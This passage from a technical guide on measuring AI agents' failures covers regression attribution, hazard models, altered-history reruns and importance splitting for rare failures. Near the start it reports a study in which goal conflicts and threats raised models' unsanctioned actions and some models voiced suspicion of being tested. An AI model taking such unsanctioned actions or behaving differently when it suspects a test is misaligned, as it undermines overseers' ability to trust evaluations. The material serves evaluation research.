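The largest effects came from instructions to pursue a goal, conflicts between goals, warnings against misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence. Where goal instructions or goal conflicts had a clear effect, they increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases, as expected. Threats and privacy of reasoning had less consistent effects. Whether the action would work made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the action's consequences did not strongly drive the behaviour. However, they acknowledge that models may have overlooked the cue, since it was often subtle while conflicts and threats could run to several paragraphs.

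Filler increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's. Averaging over all the models would hide these differences.

The researchers also estimated how much of the explained behaviour came from the strategic factors. They measured how much the regression's predictions improved with the strategic factors alone, the other factors alone, and both together. If these improvements are 60, 50 and 100, the strategic share is ½ × (60 + (100 − 50))/100 = 55%. This share is a Shapley value for two groups, with quality of prediction in place of variance. In the actual data, the strategic factors contributed slightly more than half, and for most models the share was between 30% and 70%. The share did not clearly rise or fall with model capability. The researchers left six of the 23 models out of the model-by-model comparison because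 their data were inconclusive.

More capable models appeared more sensitive to goal conflict, but this result depends heavily on the chip purchase environment. In that environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send the email in 53% of runs, while the three Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no conflict. In many of the failures, the model first asked the user for clarification, which could be sensible behaviour. When the researchers removed this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller in the more capable half of the models, so the evidence for a trend is weak. The effects of the instructions about avoiding misalignment and acting independently hardly changed.

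#### Limits of the experiment

The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues changed them until some appeared. This can bias the comparison between conditions. Suppose a tester keeps editing a scenario with a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Part of the drop would occur even if threats had no effect, because the tester selected wording that happened to work with the threat in place. To reduce this bias, the researchers tried their edits on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. They still sampled more often from the conditions they expected to produce misbehaviour, so some bias may remain. Random selection also doesn't make the environments typical of real use.

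Some models also expressed at least a suspicion that they were being tested. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of the 6,794 transcripts checked. Several factors, including oversight and efficacy, changed how often the Claude 4.5 models expressed this suspicion. A factor could therefore affect behaviour partly by making the situation look artificial.

Without an interaction term, the regression estimates one effect for each factor, whatever the values of the other factors. In the refund example, a time-out multiplies the odds of failure by 2.25 when the order number is correct and by 9.3 when it is wrong at first, but this regression would estimate a single multiplier of about 5.8. It would still predict all four success rates to within about five percentage points, because multiplying the two effects on the odds scale already produces a large joint drop in the success rate. An interaction can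 therefore be much smaller on one scale than on another.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran only one exploratory test for interactions, checking whether the action's efficacy mattered more with a goal, without oversight or with certain reasoning instructions. They found nothing significant, but this is weak evidence against such interactions. The model had no goal in 11% of runs and the action would not work in 15%, so only about 1.7% of runs combined the two. That is an average of roughly 40 runs per pairing of model and environment, and the behaviour was rare in many pairings.

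The researchers also measured how much the regression left unexplained. For selected models and environments, they ran a sample of the combinations 30 times each to separate noise from predictable differences. A regression that included extra features specific to each environment explained about half of the predictable differences on average, and the twelve main factors alone often explained much less. In one environment, the model's behaviour depended strongly on which records it was randomly assigned to review, but neither regression included that assignment. Testers should therefore record every feature they vary, even if it seems unimportant.

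### Choosing between regression and variance shares

A factorial regression uses every run to estimate all the effects. Pick and freeze needs one set of runs for comparison and another for each factor, so twelve factors at 1,000 runs per set would take 13,000 runs. But it does not require effects to add up on any particular scale, and it can treat a whole series of events as one factor. The regression in *Propensity Inference* needs only 41 numbers to describe all the differences between factor values, but including every interaction between two factors would add hundreds more.

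A regression shows whether a feature helps or harms and by how much, whereas a variance share has no direction and depends on how often the feature occurs. If time-outs occur in only 1% of scenarios and wrong order numbers still occur in half, independently of the time-outs, the time-out's share of the variance between conditions falls from 31% to about 8%. A time-out still lowers the agent's result by an average of 30 points when it occurs. A shop deciding what to repair first would want to know how often the problem occurs, while a tester looking for weaknesses would care more about the size of the effect.

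Järviniemi and colleagues' strategic share also depends on the frequencies they chose. They point out that no choice is uniquely correct, since even equal frequencies depend on which versions of a factor the researchers wrote. For features with only a few values, a tester can get both kinds of result from one factorial experiment by fitting a regression with the most plausible interactions, then computing variance shares using the target distribution's frequencies.

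### Responses that the agent helped to cause

All of these methods assume that the tester can set the inputs. The tester can't set a customer's mood at step 8 this way, because the agent helped to cause it. Suppose the agent makes a mistake at step 3 in 30% of runs. By step 8, the customer is angry in 80% of the runs with a mistake and 10% of the others. The agent succeeds in 30% of runs with a mistake and 90% of those without one, whatever the customer's mood. In the records, it succeeds in 44% of runs with an angry customer and 85% of runs with a calm one. Applying the formula for a first-order index would attribute 18% of the variance between single runs to mood, even though mood has no effect on success.

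*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test with such dependence built in. The agent chooses among acceptable and harmful actions in an ethical dilemma, and a second language model works out the consequences and writes what the agent sees next.

The tester can still vary the rules that produce the responses. In the refund test, one version of the customer might become angry after the first refusal and another after the third. The tester sets the customer's patience before the run, so it can be a factor in a regression or the frozen input in a pick-and-freeze test. The measured effect of patience covers everything that follows from it, including runs where the agent never refuses anything and patience makes no difference. To isolate the effect of anger at step 8, the tester would have to intervene during the run and change the agent's history.

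## Measuring how earlier steps change later failures

An agent that has just made a mistake may be more likely to make another. An agent that has got through a hundred steps may be more or less likely to fail at the next one than an agent that has just started. Testers describe such patterns with the *hazard*, the probability that the agent fails at a step given that it has not failed before. If $h_t$ is the hazard at step $t$, the agent completes $T$ steps without failing with probability

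$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

### Equal and independent risk at every step

The simplest model gives every step the same hazard, whatever happened earlier. With 99% reliability per step, an agent completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses the same model to calculate how many steps an agent can complete with a given probability of success $s$. If its reliability per step is $p$, the answer is

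$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With 99% reliability per step, the agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps; with 99.9%, that rises to about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same odds, though a short test might not detect the gain.

The model assumes that a single error makes the task fail. If the agent noticed and repaired nine out of ten errors, 0.1% of steps would leave an unrepaired error, and the agent would complete 100 steps 90% of the time. It also assumes that errors do not make further errors more likely, whereas in the earlier ten-step example the error rate rose from 5% to 30% after the first mistake.

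### Half-lives and falling hazards

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the simple model to data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR had run agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long people took on each one. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate of 50% on tasks that took people 59 minutes and 80% on tasks that took them 15 minutes.

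Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. The agent then has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The task length it can manage with 80% reliability should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the length it can manage with 50% reliability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this gives 19 minutes, which is close to the measured 15 minutes given the noise in the data. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. The constant-hazard curve fitted about as well as METR's own, with one parameter instead of two, but Ord did not test this formally.

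Later analyses used the Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}.$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $s$ sets the time scale, and $\kappa$ is the shape. The hazard is constant if $\kappa = 1$, falls during the task if $\kappa < 1$, and rises if $\kappa > 1$. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Hamilton that found $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. It also quotes a February 2026 revision in which Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that agents' hazards decline as a task goes on. With $\kappa = 0.6$, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard.

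### A falling hazard without any change within a task

The pooled data can show a falling hazard even if no task has one. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 1% per step, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 10%. At step 1, the average hazard is 5.5%. After ten steps, 90% of the runs on easy tasks are still going, compared with 35% of the runs on hard tasks. Easy tasks therefore make up 72% of the runs that reach step 11, and the average hazard at that step is 0.72 × 1% + 0.28 × 10%, or 3.5%.

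| Step | Share of remaining runs that are on easy tasks | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 11 | 72% | 3.5% |
| 21 | 87% | 2.2% |
| 31 | 95% | 1.5% |
| 51 | 99% | 1.1% |

The pooled hazard can fall even while the hazard for every task rises. If each task's hazard grew by 2% of its value at every step, both hazards would be 22% higher at step 11 than at step 1, but the pooled hazard would still fall from 5.5% to 4.1%.

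The same thing happens when a tester compares separate tasks of different lengths, as METR does, if each length has the same mix of easy and hard tasks. Ord noted in 2025 that such a mixture could make constant hazards look as if they were falling. Zhao shows that the problem affects every curve of the kind METR fits. METR's curve is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length. Zhao assumes that every task's hazard follows a Weibull curve with the same shape $k$, multiplied by a number that represents the task's difficulty. Some distribution of difficulties then reproduces METR's curve exactly for any $k$ of at least $\beta$. A curve with $\beta = 0.8$ could come from tasks with falling hazards ($k = 0.8$), constant hazards ($k = 1$) or rising ones ($k = 2$). More tasks would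 make the curve more precise but would not show which of these is correct.

The Weibull fits have the same weakness. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards but different difficulties and got a fitted shape of 0.53, which would normally suggest that the hazard falls steeply. A fitted shape below 1 therefore does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they go.

If $\beta$ is above 1, the hazard within tasks must rise in Zhao's model, so the curve does provide some information. $\beta$ is above 1 when the task length an agent can manage at 80% reliability is more than a quarter of the length it can manage at 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly on that boundary, with 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%.

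### What repeated runs can show

Running the same task twice helps because both runs have the same difficulty. If a task's hazard is constant, completing ten steps twice is exactly as hard as completing 20 steps once. If the hazard rises, the single run of 20 steps is harder, because the agent is more likely to fail at each step in the second half than in the first. If the hazard falls, the single run is easier.

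The table shows this for the mixture of easy and hard tasks, whose hazards start at 1% and 10% and change by 2% of their value at each step.

| | Falling hazards | Constant hazards | Rising hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of a 10-step task succeeds | 64.8% | 62.7% | 60.5% |
| Two runs of a 10-step task both succeed | 48.9% | 47.0% | 45.0% |
| One run of a 20-step task succeeds | 51.1% | 47.0% | 42.9% |

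A tester can therefore compare the last two rows without knowing which tasks are easy. In Zhao's model, two runs of a task of length $t$ both succeed (the measure pass^2) exactly as often as one run of a task of length

$$2^{1/k}\,t.$$

A value of $1/k$ below 1 means that the hazard rises, and a value above 1 means that it falls.

#### Results from METR's data

Zhao estimated $1/k$ from METR's two public sets of runs, which cover 170 and 228 tasks and share many of them. In the main analyses, no model had a 95% interval entirely above 1, so there is no evidence of falling hazards, but many intervals include 1, so falling hazards can't be ruled out. The table shows how many of the strongest models (those that complete tasks of at least 100 minutes half the time) had an interval entirely below 1.

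| Runs used | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people had actually timed | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5 in the first data set, the estimate from different batches was 0.30, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.54. At that estimate, two runs of a one-hour task would both succeed about as often as one run of a 74-minute task. With a constant hazard, they would both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. So GPT-5 tended to get the same result in both runs of a given task.

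Zhao also cites a separate analysis of the same data by Merlet Echavarría. On average, the task length at which agents had a 50% chance of succeeding in a single run was 2.3 to 2.4 times the length at which they had a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. If hazards were constant, the ratio would be 4.

#### Assumptions

These results support a rising hazard only if several things are true:

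- **Independent runs.** Runs launched together may share a fault, which makes them agree more often and the hazard appear to rise. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches.
- **The same mix of difficulty at every length.** Long tasks may take people more time but must not be harder per minute.
- **Reruns unrelated to difficulty.** METR must not have repeated some tasks more often because of how hard they were. In one of Zhao's examples, selecting harder and longer tasks more often raises the estimate of $1/k$ from 1 to 1.14.
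- **The right curve.** Zhao shows that the direction of the result does not depend on the Weibull form within tasks, but the estimate still assumes that METR's curve describes success across tasks.
- **Short tasks behave like the start of long ones.** A one-hour task must carry the same risk as the first hour of a two-hour task.

METR's data cannot test the last assumption because each task has only one length. A two-hour task may require an idea the agent never has, while a one-hour task does not. The agent would then fail long tasks consistently even if its risk of error did not grow as it worked. Zhao acknowledges that the data fit this explanation as well as they fit a risk that rises during each task.

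The third row of the table is another reason for caution, because the evidence for rising hazards among the strongest models in the second data set disappears when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. Zhao suggests that errors in the recorded times or a different mix of tasks may be responsible, but could not establish either. The results therefore give good reason to doubt that hazards fall, but much weaker evidence that they rise.

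### Counting failures step by step

A tester who knows when each run failed can measure the hazard at a step directly by dividing the number of runs that failed there by the number that reached it. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, did this with 84,540 episodes of a task modelled on the marshmallow test for children. At each of 20 steps, the agent could either wait or take one marshmallow and end the episode, which counted as a failure. If it waited to the end, it got two marshmallows.

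About 6.2% of agents failed at the first step. Among the rest, the hazard averaged about 0.7% per step. This drop may partly reflect differences between episodes, because the data combine eight models and 64 sets of instructions. For example, telling the agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of failing by 8.65. Episodes with such instructions tended to end early, so those that remained mostly had a low hazard.

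The pattern also differed between models. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, peaked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and peaked both early and late for Llama 3.1 8B. Each curve still combines all 64 sets of instructions. Splitting each model's episodes by instruction set leaves about 165 per set, so a hazard of 0.7% would produce only about one failure per step. Measuring how the hazard changes under fixed conditions would take far more episodes.

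A hazard can also rise because the later steps are harder. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave a 400-step bookkeeping task to Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its reasoning mode switched off. At each step the model received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy the code and add the numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of adding the numbers.

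The hazard for errors about duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. But a code can repeat after 150 or 300 steps only late in the episode, and such repeats are hard to recognise. For codes that repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so it did not get worse at recognising these. However, it wrongly reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 opportunities in the first half and 39 times in 3,740 in the second. By the second half, more steps had passed, the context was longer and more codes had appeared, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes.

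### Continuing runs from an altered history

To find out whether an earlier step causes later failures, a tester can change that step and leave everything else alone. This requires a *saved state*, a stored copy of the environment and the history from which a run can continue. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Run the agent up to a chosen step and save the state.
2. Make a copy in which one earlier step is different.
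3. Continue the run several times from each version, with fresh randomness.
4. Compare the outcomes.

Suppose the shop saves 50 runs just after the agent has found the customer's order. In the altered copies, the agent first looked up a wrong order and then the right one. The shop continues each version ten times. If $\bar{Y}_i$ is the success rate from saved state $i$ and $\bar{Y}_i'$ the success rate from its altered copy, the estimated effect of the early slip over $M$ saved states is

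$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\bar{Y}_i' - \bar{Y}_i\big).$$

Logged runs with a wrong lookup may fail more often because their customers gave confusing information. Here, both versions have the same customer and order.

The saved states are the independent units, just as scenarios were for an overall success rate. Let $V_\Delta$ be the variance of the true effect between saved states, $V_w$ the average variance between continuations of the same version, and $n$ the number of continuations per version. Then

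$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{V_\Delta + 2V_w/n}{M}.$$

With $V_\Delta = 0.04$ and $V_w = 0.15$, the 50 saved states and ten continuations per version give a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If success falls from 80% to 65%, the 95% interval for the effect is about −22 to −8 points. A hundred continuations per version would reduce the standard error only to 2.9 points, so extra runs are more useful on new saved states.

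#### Altering, removing or redrawing a step

An altered step changes what the agent reads and may change the environment, and either can affect the outcome. If the new step issues a refund, for example, the database must contain that refund. The tester can keep the steps between the change and the saved state as they were, which measures only the effect of having the changed step in the history, or let the agent redo them, which measures all the consequences of the change.

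Removing a step shows whether the agent needs its information or is misled by it. The tester can remove the text but leave the environment unchanged, as software does when it cuts old messages from the context. The agent may then repeat an action because its context no longer shows that the action was taken.

*Redrawing* means returning to the moment before a step and letting the agent choose again. This shows how much the outcome depends on that choice. In the earlier consent example, the old agent asked half the time and succeeded in 45% of runs, so the variance of a single outcome is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. It succeeded in 90% of the runs where it asked and none of the runs where it didn't. Both rates are 45 points from the mean, so the choice explains 0.45² = 0.2025 of the variance, or 82%. This is the first-order sensitivity index from the previous section, applied to a step instead of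 a scenario feature.

#### Two conditions

The first condition is that a restored, unaltered copy must continue just as the original run would have. The tester therefore has to save the simulated customer's memory, open tool sessions, the clock, the files, and any notes that the agent's software keeps outside the conversation. To check the restoration, the tester can continue some unaltered copies and compare their outcomes with those of uninterrupted runs. When a computer went to sleep during two episodes, Serval avoided having to restore them by discarding both and starting again from the first step.

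The second condition is that the agent could plausibly have produced the altered history. If the tester inserts a clumsy sentence that the agent would never write, the agent's later behaviour may be a reaction to the strange text. Redrawing satisfies this condition because the agent itself produces the alternative. For other changes, the tester can take real mistakes from the agent's other runs of the same scenario. The result still applies only to that kind of mistake, since a wrong order number, for example, may do more harm than a misspelt name.

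### Errors planted in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* used planted errors to find out why models get worse over many turns. The experimenters gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error by turn 15 in half its attempts. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would have produced the same result.

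One possible explanation was that models find any long context difficult. Another was that they imitate the errors in it, which the paper calls *self-conditioning*. The experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then tested the model at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. An old error could therefore lower the score only by making the model more likely to make a new one.

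Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 with the same history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Making models larger reduced the problem of length but not self-conditioning.

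The Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software removed earlier turns' reasoning from the context. Reinforcement learning may also have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

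Showing the model only its most recent turns also helped. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. It would be dangerous in the refund test, where the agent might no longer see that the customer had consented. Asking models to check their earlier answers had mixed results, because the checks used up the context and sometimes introduced new mistakes.

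It is less clear how common self-conditioning is in realistic work. The experimenters read existing annotations of failed agent runs and judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household test ALFWorld. They had no altered copies of these runs for comparison, so some agents may have repeated mistakes because the task was too hard.

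Reasoning may not protect models in every setting. In Nam and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, was among the models that did worse after wrong answers. In mathematics and coding, an earlier wrong attempt can suggest a wrong approach as well as a wrong number.

In its bookkeeping experiment, Serval changed the model's count of records in a single step, at some point after step 100, to a number ten too high, and then let the run continue to step 200. In all 20 episodes, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 episodes.

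This shows that the model takes its count from its own previous answers. It does not show how much harm the model's natural errors would do, because Qwen3-8B had made no counting errors in 8,000 steps without added text, so it would hardly ever have made an error of ten on its own. The instructions also required the model to keep a running count, so continuing from the last number was a reasonable way to do the task. A tester who wanted to measure the effect of natural errors would have to plant errors of the kind the model actually makes.

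### Extra text in the context

Agent software often adds text to each message, such as rules, search results or notes from earlier work. Serval tested this by adding a block of text before every record. The software then dropped the block from the history, so the blocks did not accumulate. The table shows results from one of the two computers used.

| Text added before each record | Episodes with a counting error | Hazard for duplicate errors | Error rate for copying codes and adding |
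|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| The rules of the task again | 6 of 8 | 14% | 0.7% |
| A list of the codes seen so far | 20 of 20 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Irrelevant prose and invented codes | 20 of 20 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

A single overall error rate would have hidden most of these effects. The list of codes helped the model recognise duplicates but made it lose count in every episode. Repeating the rules led to an error about duplicates within the first 25 steps in all eight episodes, though a developer might expect it to be harmless. None of the blocks had a clear effect on copying and adding. A tester therefore has to score each part of the agent's work separately to find out what a piece of added text does.

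Serval then tested whether reminders could prevent or correct these errors. With the irrelevant block and 200 steps, the model lost count in 15 of 20 episodes. When an exact reminder of the count followed the block, the model lost count in none. Neutral text of the same length did not help, and the model made errors in 19 of 20 episodes. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 episodes that needed one, the model recovered for at least five steps in eight, but later lost count again in four of those. The reminders came from a program that always had the right count, and a real agent may not have such a program.

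These results come from one small model without reasoning, on one artificial task in French. They show that added text can cause failures, but not how often it does so in current agents.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested a larger model on a task closer to office work. The agent carried out the steps of a purchasing project while the user cancelled some steps and asked about others already done. It had to avoid repeating a step unless the user ordered it to. When Qwen3-235B worked from the conversation alone, without reasoning at each turn, it completed 38% of the episodes without a mistake. With an exact checklist of what it had done, it completed 55% of the same episodes without a mistake.

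The checklist added no new facts about the agent's past actions, since the conversation already recorded them. The way the software presents the history can therefore change the outcome even when the history stays the same. But accurate information was often not enough. In one episode, the agent repeated a step that the checklist had marked as done. Telling the agent at each turn what the record implied raised the success rate to 84%, and blocking forbidden actions raised it to 98%. The differences were smaller when the agent reasoned at each turn.

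### Removing past results

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, removed the history from agents that choose scientific experiments. The agent had to find the best combination of ingredients and conditions, such as a base, a solvent and a temperature. In each of ten rounds, it chose several combinations and received their results from an existing data set. A good strategy balances *exploitation*, trying combinations similar to the best one so far, against *exploration*, trying uncertain ones that might be better.

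The study covered five models and seven data sets, with 15 repetitions of each condition. When the models could see their past results, they tended to choose combinations close to those they had already tried. Models with reasoning switched on stayed even closer to their past choices than the same models without it, although they mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning. Reasoning protected the Qwen3 models from wrong totals in the addition task, but in this study it made the agents' choices depend more on the context.

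To test whether the past results caused this behaviour, Akke and colleagues gave agents a statistical tool that learned from all the results. One version of the agents also saw the past results in its context, while the other could learn about them only through the tool. The agents without the results in their context chose uncertain combinations much more often, about as often as a standard statistical method that deliberately explores. Their statements about exploring also matched their choices better.

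The effect of more exploration on the score varied between data sets, and Akke and colleagues could not determine whether it was positive or negative overall. Removing the results seemed to help more on data sets that reward exploration, with a correlation of 0.6, but with only seven data sets, the 95% interval ran from −0.25 to 0.96. A step can therefore strongly affect what an agent does next without measurably changing whether it succeeds, so a tester should record both.

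Removing the results also made the agents depend more on the tool, whose recommendations may favour exploration. The experiment therefore compares two agent designs and does not isolate the effect of any single past result. A tester could measure that effect by saving the state after round five, removing one earlier round of results at a time, and comparing the agent's next choices.

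## Estimating rare failures over long episodes

Saved states can also help a tester measure failures that are too rare to show up in an ordinary test. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step fails in about 1 in 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, so a test of a few hundred runs would almost certainly miss the failure.

### No failures in n runs

If an agent fails with probability $p$ per episode, $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

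$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. The runs must be independent, so 300 runs on 30 scenarios don't give the same bound for the wider population of scenarios.

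Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it. With $N$ direct runs, the standard error divided by the true rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about a million runs. Even rarer failures can matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, a failure probability of one in a billion could still produce many failures.

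### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

*Importance splitting* replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. The method dates from the 1950s, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). Suppose the refund agent very occasionally sends money to a stranger's card, and that four things have to happen first:

1. The agent opens another customer's order.
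2. It asks for consent to the return without noticing the wrong name.
3. The customer agrees without noticing the wrong item.
4. The agent calls the return tool without a final check.

Each of these is a *level* on the way to failure. If $p_k$ is the probability that a run reaches level $k$ given that it reached the previous level, the probability of failure is the product $p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4$. For example, if each $p_k$ were 0.1, the probability of failure would be 1 in 10,000.

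López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, uses splitting to estimate how often a wireless network fails to recover from a long delay. With 1,000 partial runs per level, the same procedure for the refund agent is:

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios and run the agent on each until it reaches level 1 or the episode ends. Save the state of every run that reaches level 1. There will be about 100.
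2. Draw 1,000 times from these saved states, with replacement, and continue each copy with fresh randomness until it reaches level 2 or the episode ends. Save the states that reach level 2.
3. Do the same for levels 3 and 4.
4. Multiply the four observed shares.

If $M$ is the number of partial runs per level, the usual approximation for the relative variance, which treats the levels as independent, is

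$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{1-p_k}{p_k M} = 4 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 1000} = 0.036.$$

The relative error is the square root, about 19%. With 4,000 direct runs it would be 158%. Those runs would contain no failure 67% of the time, and a single failure would give an estimate of 2.5 in 10,000. Direct sampling would need about 278,000 runs to reach 19%. The 4,000 partial runs also take less computation than 4,000 complete ones, because three quarters of them start partway through an episode.

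Adding more levels soon stops helping. With the same 4,000 partial runs divided equally among the levels, two levels with a probability of 0.01 each give a relative error of 31%. Eight levels with a probability of about 0.32 each give 19%, the same as four levels.

Levels that correspond to real stages rarely have equal probabilities. If the probabilities were 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, their product would still be 1 in 10,000, but the relative error with 1,000 partial runs per level would rise to 34%, because only about ten of the last 1,000 runs would reach the final level. Moving runs from the early levels to the last one could reduce the error to 25%. López does this by continuing at each level until it has enough attempts and enough successes, which introduces a small bias.

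Another option is to choose the levels during the test. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) describes a version that repeatedly removes the runs that have made the least progress and sets each level from the progress of the current runs. Fixed levels, however, show which safeguard is weak, such as the agent's check of the name or the customer's check of the item.

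López also compares control policies by continuing saved states under each one. A shop could similarly start a new version of its agent from states in which the old one had opened a wrong order, and measure how often the new version detects the mistake. This would show whether the new version recovers better from the old agent's mistakes, but not how often it fails overall, because it might open wrong orders in different situations.

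### Copies with the same ancestor

The 19% relative error is too low if some saved states are much more dangerous than others. Suppose one in ten of the states saved at level 1 always leads to level 2, because the two customers have the same name, and the others never do. The probability of reaching level 2 is still 0.1. But the tester has only 100 saved states at level 1, of which about ten are dangerous, give or take three. Making 1,000 copies of the 100 states doesn't reduce this uncertainty, and the relative error of the final estimate rises to about 35%.

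The copies become more closely related at each level. Even if all saved states were equally dangerous, the about 100 runs that end in failure would descend from fewer than 40 of the states saved at level 1. A tester who reads these failures will therefore often see the same customer and the same early mistake. The simplest way to get a reliable error bar is to repeat the whole procedure several times with new scenarios and calculate the standard error from the separate estimates.

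### Measuring progress towards failure

The tester needs a measure of progress, often called a *reaction coordinate*, to decide which runs to copy. In theory, the best measure is the probability that a run will end in failure given its current state, which mathematicians call the *committor*. *Computing non-equilibrium trajectories by a deep learning approach* (2022) explains that measures closer to the committor give estimates with less variance, but that the committor is what these methods are trying to compute. Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, found that with other measures the estimates could behave very differently from what the theory predicts.

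A poor measure can miss a route to failure in two ways. First, some failures never pass through the chosen levels. If a fraudulent customer persuades the agent to change the card on the correct order, the money goes to a stranger without the agent ever opening a wrong order. The four levels leave out this route, so repeating the procedure does not correct the underestimate.

The second is that a dangerous run may look no different from the others at an early level. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the runs that reach level 1 involves a damaged customer record, and half of these end in failure. This raises the failure rate from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000. A set of 100 saved states will include such a run only about 10% of the time. Most estimates will be near 1 in 10,000, and the occasional one that includes a damaged record will be near 6 in 10,000. The estimates are correct on average, but there is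 about a 60% chance that five repetitions will all miss the damaged record and produce similar estimates that are a third too low.

Physical systems often have an obvious measure of how close they are to failure, such as the distance between two aircraft, but conversations usually don't. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates how often users get a language model to break its safety rules, makes this point and learns a measure from data. For agents, the measure might come from a program that predicts failure from an unfinished episode. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes such a predictor for web agents, trained with labels marking the first serious mistake the agent did not correct. A predictor trained on common failures may still miss rare ones.

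### Searching for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for failures directly. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, let a learning algorithm choose the disturbances in a simulation, such as gusts of wind or other people's movements, instead of drawing them at random. As in the earlier discussion of event order, the probability $d(z_t \mid s_t)$ of each disturbance $z_t$ depends on the current state $s_t$. The algorithm looks for the sequence with the highest probability among those that end in failure:

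$$\max_{z_0,\ldots,z_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} d(z_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to failure at the end of the episode.}$$

The sequence needs to be likely because almost any system fails if everything around it goes wrong. For example, a car cannot avoid an oncoming vehicle that swerves into its lane at the last moment. In the refund test, suppose that a time-out (probability 0.05), a wrong order number (0.1) and a careless reply (0.1) together lead to a failure. That sequence has probability 0.0005, so finding it is more useful to the shop than finding a failure that requires five time-outs, which has probability 0.0000003.

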